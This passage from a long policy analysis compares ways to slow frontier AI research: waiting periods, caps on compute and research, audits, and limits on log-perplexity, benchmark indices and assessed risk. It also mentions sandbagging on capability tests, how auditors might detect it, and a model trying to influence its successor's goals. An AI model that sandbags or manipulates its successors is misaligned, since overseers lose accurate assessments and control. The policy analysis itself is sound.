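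Two analyses published within days of the essay estimated the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median results for two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives results for superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
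|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for the two automation milestones) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling of how AI would speed up its own development. The distributions behind the medians are also wide. The pattern arises because each model starts helping with research later, which delays its successor, and these delays add up over several generations. But each generation loses much less than the full wait, because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If six generations separated today's models from superintelligence, a total delay of 126 days would average 21 days per generation.

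Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also uses six generations, but assumes that nothing progresses during each wait. Even on that generous assumption, the 14-day version gives a total delay of 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate for a technology that may kill everyone, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add less time than that.

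The wording would also allow a company to release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last, and use each one immediately. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. He supports waiting periods but wants a longer one, and he has more confidence than Amodei in caps on research compute.

The same modelling implies that Anthropic's six-week delay of pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay holds back one model while research towards later models continues. A short wait applied to every model postpones dangerous capabilities more than a longer delay to one training run.

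Enforcing either rule means examining what a model did and deciding whether it was helping with AI research. The decision is easy when an agent tunes a training run, but harder when it fixes a data-storage program that researchers also use. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Amodei's rule covers only work meant to improve capabilities, so a company could describe a mixed project as safety research and start at once.

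### Restricting research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement goes furthest. It limits training runs and also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, want to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

It sorts new training runs into three tiers, with example thresholds:

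| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The argument for restricting research as well is that the lowest tier leaves room for useful algorithmic experiments. In the earlier example of a company testing a new optimiser, every experiment before the larger trial used 10^21 FLOP or less. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, can perform a run of that size in about a day and a half at 50% utilisation, and would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small, well-funded team could therefore keep improving algorithms without needing permission for a run, and each improvement would make models trained in the permitted tiers more capable. Banning those experiments through FLOP limits alone would mean monitoring clusters that many businesses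 and universities could afford.

Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor researchers and the methods they use. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to interview researchers, gather intelligence on them and protect whistleblowers. In the middle tier, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods. A new method appearing in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research.

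The list of approved methods can reveal a discovery only when a developer uses that discovery in a monitored run. A team could keep a discovery secret for years, or use it only in small runs. There may also be more people to watch as AI models reduce the expertise needed for research. According to the draft agreement itself, advances in AI or in development methods would weaken it. This is one reason its sponsors want it ready before governments decide they need it.

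The harm to legitimate research is also greatest here. Better optimisers and more efficient architectures improve scientific and commercial models as well as frontier ones, so a ban on developing them would also restrict universities that have never trained a large model. Scher and colleagues cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents, want the rules to be as narrow as possible, and would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. But unlike many weapons designs, general-purpose training methods have more than one application. felipecalerof expects restrictions on what companies, start-ups and academics may research to cause great economic and political harm, and prefers to limit compute.

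### What counts as development

All the limits on compute depend on sorting operations into categories, and companies have a strong reason to sort them in their own favour. Under felipecalerof's rule, compute use counts as development if the output benefits the company's research in some way and the company either controls the compute or pays for it through another company's service. This covers most synthetic data, including answers bought from a rival's model. It also covers failed runs and experiments that only taught researchers something, both of which the European Commission leaves out when it counts the compute behind a model.

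"In some way" is broad, however. Using a model to prepare the company's accounts is not AI research, although the savings leave more money for research. The same model might help a manager plan next year's experiments in the morning and draft a contract in the afternoon. A strict reading would count nearly everything the company does internally, while a loose one would let the company describe research as office work. Some over-counting may be tolerable if the allowance is large enough to cover office use, because the regulator then has fewer borderline cases to settle.

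felipecalerof would measure the limit in FLOP because a limit on spending or chip-hours would be easier to game and would affect companies unevenly. A company with cheap chips of its own design could do more research under a spending limit than one that rents, and a limit on chip-hours would favor the company with the newest chips.

felipecalerof's rough check is to subtract inference from all the compute a company owns. Suppose it has 100 units and reports 60 for inference and 40 for development. If it really uses 55 for inference, the subtraction still gives 40, because the false figure is one of the numbers in the calculation. To find the missing 5 units, an auditor needs independent evidence of inference, such as customers' bills. Free services don't produce bills. In the first half of 2026, free access to Claude cost Anthropic up to 11% as much as training, research and internal use,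 so even honest records could leave room for a sizeable error.

A cruder way around the rules is to split a company into subsidiaries. Two subsidiaries could use 200 units if each had an allowance of 100, and five could use 100 units tax-free if the first 20 were exempt for each. felipecalerof says that the regulator would have to prevent this or count related companies' use together. Tax and competition law already use common ownership to identify related companies, but that test wouldn't cover two independent companies that agree to divide up the experiments and share the results.

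### Inspection inside the companies

An outside inspector who sees only power use and chip counts can't tell an experiment from a customer's request. felipecalerof would rely on the internal records that companies already need to manage scarce chips. The AI Futures Project would add auditors with extensive access, treated much like privileged employees. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating, since many people would have to stay silent to hide a large research programme.

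Companies have reasons to resist this kind of access. An auditor who can tell whether a job is research will probably also learn what the research is about, and may later work for a competitor. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By December, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators had useful access but not all that the companies had promised, because protecting intellectual property made full access expensive and awkward to provide. Auditors enforcing a compute limit would need to see more than these evaluators, whose access was voluntary and meant for judging safety, and their findings might cost the companies money.

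Technical tools might reduce the conflict. AI models could inspect the records and report only whether the company had complied. The company could then wipe the models' memories. Hardware features or mathematical proofs could confirm what a program did without revealing all of its contents. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors would be enough for domestic rules. It thinks these tools would make cheating even harder, because a company would probably have to tamper with its own data centres to defeat them.

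An international agreement needs stronger checks, because a government has more ways to cheat than a company. Scher and colleagues would begin with continuous physical access to chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring to build into them. Devices that record network traffic could also help, but without careful design they might expose users' private data.

### Published research and rivals abroad

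A cap on each company's research doesn't limit the ideas it can get from others. Ten companies that each stay within their cap can together do ten times as much research as one, and each benefits from what the others publish. felipecalerof accepts that the government might also need to cap the whole field. Company caps, like caps on single training runs, also let followers catch up with the leaders.

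A field-wide cap would require someone to divide the allowed compute among companies. Tradable permits are the usual way to divide a cap on carbon emissions, but felipecalerof thinks they fit AI poorly. A tonne of carbon does the same harm regardless of its source, but a FLOP may be more dangerous at a frontier laboratory than at a start-up. If the leading laboratory could buy permits from companies doing harmless work, total compute would stay the same while frontier research increased.

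The AI Futures Project's publication requirement makes this trade-off harder, because it discourages companies from using their safety compute for capabilities research but also lets foreign developers read the results. The group therefore would require companies to publish only safety research under domestic rules, and all AI research only under an international agreement. It adds that this choice depends on how much foreign companies would steal anyway.

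Slower American research would also leave China with less to copy. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on American compute or AI research labour would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute used, so a large cut in compute sets capability back by less than the size of the cut suggests.

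The size of the cut matters a lot. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, halving it would return a company to the amount it had about five months earlier, and the twelvefold cut in the earlier table would return it to the amount it had 18 months earlier. The company would keep everything it had learned since then, so its models wouldn't fall back that far. But a cut of that size leaves much less room for error, and the AI Futures Project itself expects domestic rules to provide at most about a year of delay. It looks to an international agreement for longer delays.

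### Moving resources instead of slowing down

Even a well-enforced limit could delay new medicines and other useful technologies, and the Institute for Progress thinks governments shouldn't impose one lightly. The institute also questions whether automated research will speed up progress dramatically. Full automation might only sustain the current trend, shortages of data could hold models back, and success at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. The institute also noted that Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken this last argument, though they cover only one company.

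The institute is open to a version of pacing that redirects chips and staff once automated research crosses a danger threshold. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this version than they do today. The resources would go to almost the same places as under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, but only after a specific danger appeared, and in proportions not fixed in advance.

That approach sacrifices less if the danger never appears, but it depends on thresholds that the institute has not yet set. A company that is short of compute for its customers could immediately use the freed chips to serve them. Reassigning researchers is harder, since a specialist in pre-training may be much less productive in biosecurity or customer support.

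Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They worry about governments regulating badly, and want to avoid rules that punish more cautious companies and countries or that concentrate power in a few firms. A waiting period that only one company observes would punish that company for its caution, and an auditing regime that only the largest companies could afford might concentrate power in their hands.

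None of the 23 recommendations by Fist and colleagues caps research compute. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, and better information about how far companies have automated their research. The center and industry would also work together on verification tools and arrange the construction of a data center whose use inspectors could fully verify. Fist and colleagues chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless.

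The AI Futures Project would do more in advance. It wants the government and companies to pilot a safety minimum of 5 to 20% now, partly because nobody knows how the publication rules would work in practice. felipecalerof sees arguments for and against adopting a weak limit early. It would be easier to strengthen in an emergency, but a government with the power to slow research may use that power when another measure would work better.

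## Limits based on measured capability

A government could also prohibit any model that scores above a set limit on some measure of capability, however the developer trained it. Better methods raise the score just as more compute does, so the regulator wouldn't have to estimate algorithmic progress or keep lowering the limit to offset it.

Capability limits are hard to design because they need a measure that tracks dangerous abilities and is difficult to manipulate. Published proposals for this measure include a model's prediction error, a combined benchmark score, and an expert estimate of risk.

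### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity "and other measurements". He also released OpenAI's scores for the first time. These scores come from base models tested on part of OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of its training data.

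Suppose a test text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.03, is the log-perplexity. If a better model raises the last probability to 20%, its negative logarithm falls to 1.61 and the average to 0.80. Reversing the calculation converts a score back into the typical probability the model gives a correct token. The third column below shows this probability for OpenAI's figures, assuming that they also use natural logarithms.

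| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

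Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before crossing it. Further limits would follow. His example milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a reasoning model's written working for misbehaviour. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one. He expects that by then current methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

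OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the scores for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

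Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. But he thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A training-compute cap would do little to prevent this, but the advances would lower log-perplexity, so developers would reach his log-perplexity limit sooner.

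### Equal scores from unequal compute

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the start-up Magic, gives an example of better methods lowering prediction error without more compute. It compares Magic's own model with DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code. Both scored 0.202 bits per byte, which is the total prediction error divided by the length of the text in bytes. DeepSeek's training run used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and Magic's used about 1.6 × 10^23, a sixtieth as much.

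The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP. That cap would prohibit DeepSeek's run and could allow Magic's, although the two models predict this code equally well. A limit on prediction error would treat them the same. The figures come from Magic, which has a commercial interest in looking efficient.

### Gains that log-perplexity misses

Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do, but Pachocki acknowledges that it does not reduce log-perplexity. In the test, a base model predicts the next token of a fixed text without reasoning first. If the base model gives the right answer to a problem a probability of 10%, reinforcement learning might teach it to write out its reasoning and reach that answer 90% of the time, but the base model's score would stay the same.

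In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. If that is right, a limit set just below that score in 2023 would have allowed GPT-5.2 and prohibited GPT-4.5, which scored better than either. The limit would then have prohibited the less capable model, since even the earlier GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.5.

Pachocki answers that pre-training creates a model's latent abilities and later training brings them out. GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing, which is why OpenAI later trained models specifically to do it. On this view, a log-perplexity limit restricts those latent abilities, and improvements from later training should eventually run out. But OpenAI was still finding such improvements almost three years after GPT-4. A limit on log-perplexity alone would also encourage companies to move compute into post-training, where it would not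 affect the score.

Differences between companies' post-training can be just as large. On Magic's private code, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.203, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nemotron was better at predicting worked solutions to mathematics problems, scoring 0.619 against DeepSeek's 0.678 (lower is better). Yet the finished Nemotron model solved only 27% of a private set of competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek model solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

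thezvi also questions how much of the jump in mathematics the lower log-perplexity explains. Other things were improving at the same time, so a correlation between the two doesn't establish that one caused the other. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A government choosing a limit would have the same problem with the next one.

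### Comparing scores between companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one tokeniser splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 900. A model that scores 0.91 nats per token with the first has a total error of 910 nats. An equally good model using the second would have the same total error but score 910 / 900, or 1.01. Bits per byte avoids this discrepancy because the file is 4,000 bytes either way. The total error of 910 nats is about 1,313 bits, so both models would score 0.33.

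This may affect OpenAI's own chart. The company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published scores might not correct for the change. If the newer tokeniser produces fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, the later models are better than they look next to GPT-4, and some of the apparent standstill after 2023 is an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the more general possibility that the measurement produces the shape of the curve. thezvi doubts this but notes that the held-out set is small, which makes chance differences more likely.

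The result also depends on the text used for testing. Magic estimated that DeepSeek's recipe would need 21 times as much compute to match Magic's on mathematics papers, 48 times as much on private code and 127 times as much on worked mathematics solutions. OpenAI tests on code because it relies most on that result today, but Pachocki calls code a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Under a binding limit, a company could exploit such differences by leaving most code out of pre-training and adding it afterwards.

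Microsoft offers the only direct comparison with another company so far. Its MAI-2 base model, which uses the same tokeniser as GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called its access to the test set a special case and said that the industry would need other test sets, and perhaps scores in bits per byte. A public test set could end up in training data, while a company's private code is hard for outsiders to inspect. An auditor could instead keep the test text secret and run each base model on it. The scoring software would also need checking, because Magic found faults in some of the standard programs it used to calculate scores.

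Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, either. Code contains arbitrary choices that no model can predict, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. In the transformer experiments described earlier, error above the floor fell with compute to the power of −0.093. If the same exponent applied to OpenAI's code, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about seven times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.40, and about 4,800 times as much with a floor of 0.65. Pachocki expects each small improvement near the floor to bring a larger gain in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits could therefore permit bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

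### Supporters and critics

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits and suggested discussing them as part of the safety standards that companies had promised to develop under the White House accord. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it was much better than compute alone because it captures efficiency gains. thezvi wants every frontier developer to publish scores, even if they aren't comparable at first, because the trend across one company's models is already informative.

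Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. He stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for the drawbacks.

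Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. A model can get better at predicting what people write without becoming more truthful. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals would accept a shared limit, especially Anthropic, now a public company, and developers who release their models for anyone to download. Pachocki acknowledges that disclosure also has a drawback, because it shows competitors how far a company has got.

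### A limit on a capability index

A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models, so it captures the reasoning gains that log-perplexity misses. Epoch AI currently uses 59 benchmarks to calculate it for 264 models. AI Futures Project suggests using this kind of measure, perhaps focused on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. The project would mainly use the results to adjust companies' compute shares, but it also describes a direct limit, under which companies could not use models above a certain score for AI research.

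The main technical problem is that benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models as models improve. Suppose a test has 100 questions and two of them have wrong answer keys. Every model that can solve the other 98 scores 98%, however much stronger one is than another. Epoch AI has to keep adding harder tests, and each addition can shift the scale. If the new tests are mostly about coding, a model that is unusually good at coding moves up. A legal limit needs a fixed scale, but freezing the list of benchmarks would leave the regulator with tests that no longer separate the best models.

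Models may also have seen the questions in training. The index still includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it stopped reporting results on this test because they increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training. Under a capability limit, scores inflated this way could block a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessors. AI Futures Project recommends including some private benchmarks, which are harder to game.

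A limit based on measured capability would give companies a reason to want low test scores. A developer could train a model to deliberately fail tests of AI research, a practice called *sandbagging*. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect it. They could fine-tune the model on research tasks, since a model that already has the ability should improve much faster than one that has to learn it. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to fail. Both checks require far more access than an ordinary customer has.

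Developers also can't get a meaningful index score until post-training is at least under way, because base models respond so erratically to small changes in a prompt that Magic considers tests based on their answers unreliable. By then the model exists, and someone could steal it or use it inside the company before testing is complete. Developers can measure log-perplexity repeatedly during pre-training and stop before they cross a limit. They can also predict it from smaller runs with a scaling law, though a new method may make the prediction wrong.

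Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" would allow log-perplexity and an index to be used together. A log-perplexity limit could stop a pre-training run in progress, and an index could detect gains made after pre-training, as in a model like GPT-5.2. Developers would still need to agree on how much computation a model may use per answer during the tests, because reasoning for longer raises the score without changing the model.

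### A maximum assessed risk

AI Futures Project regards capability as only a proxy for danger, and its preferred long-term system would limit estimated risk instead. Several independent assessors with employee-like access would examine each company and estimate how likely its operations were to cause a catastrophe over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum.

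AI Futures Project's illustrative maximum is about a 1% chance of catastrophe a month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months and 66% after three years. A monthly maximum therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the dangerous period is short or the maximum falls over time. The group acknowledges that 1% is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% figure comes from a hypothetical example, because the group is highly uncertain how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment will be. In the example, assessors put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at around 40% under a system like this that still keeps the United States ahead of China.

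Unlike the other limits, this one would reward precautions directly. A company could lower its assessed risk by choosing an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or by withdrawing a model caught trying to influence its successor's goals. A company with a strong safety case could move faster. Better monitoring would not change a model's log-perplexity or its score on a benchmark index.

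The weakness of this approach is that the risk estimate depends on judgement. Assessors can't check it against the frequency of past disasters when a single disaster would be irreversible, and two competent assessors might differ by a factor of ten. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project accepts these objections and adds that a limit on near-term risk might do little for long-term alignment research. It also expects the system to need more preparation than limits on compute.

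The table compares these three measures with the two compute-based ones.

| Measure | What it registers | When someone can read it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | The size of one run, whatever the methods | Before the run, from the plan, and during it, from chip logs | An inspector with data-centre records |
| Development compute | All compute for research and final runs, but not what the research discovers | Throughout the year | An auditor who can tell research from customer use |
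| Log-perplexity | Gains in pre-training from compute, data and methods | During pre-training, with forecasts from smaller runs | An auditor with the base model and a secret test text |
| Capability index | Gains from every stage of training, on tasks that the benchmarks cover | Once post-training is under way or complete | Outside evaluators with access to internal models |
| Assessed risk | Capability, safeguards and how the company operates | Before each period, as a forecast | Assessors with an employee's access, though nobody can verify the estimate itself |
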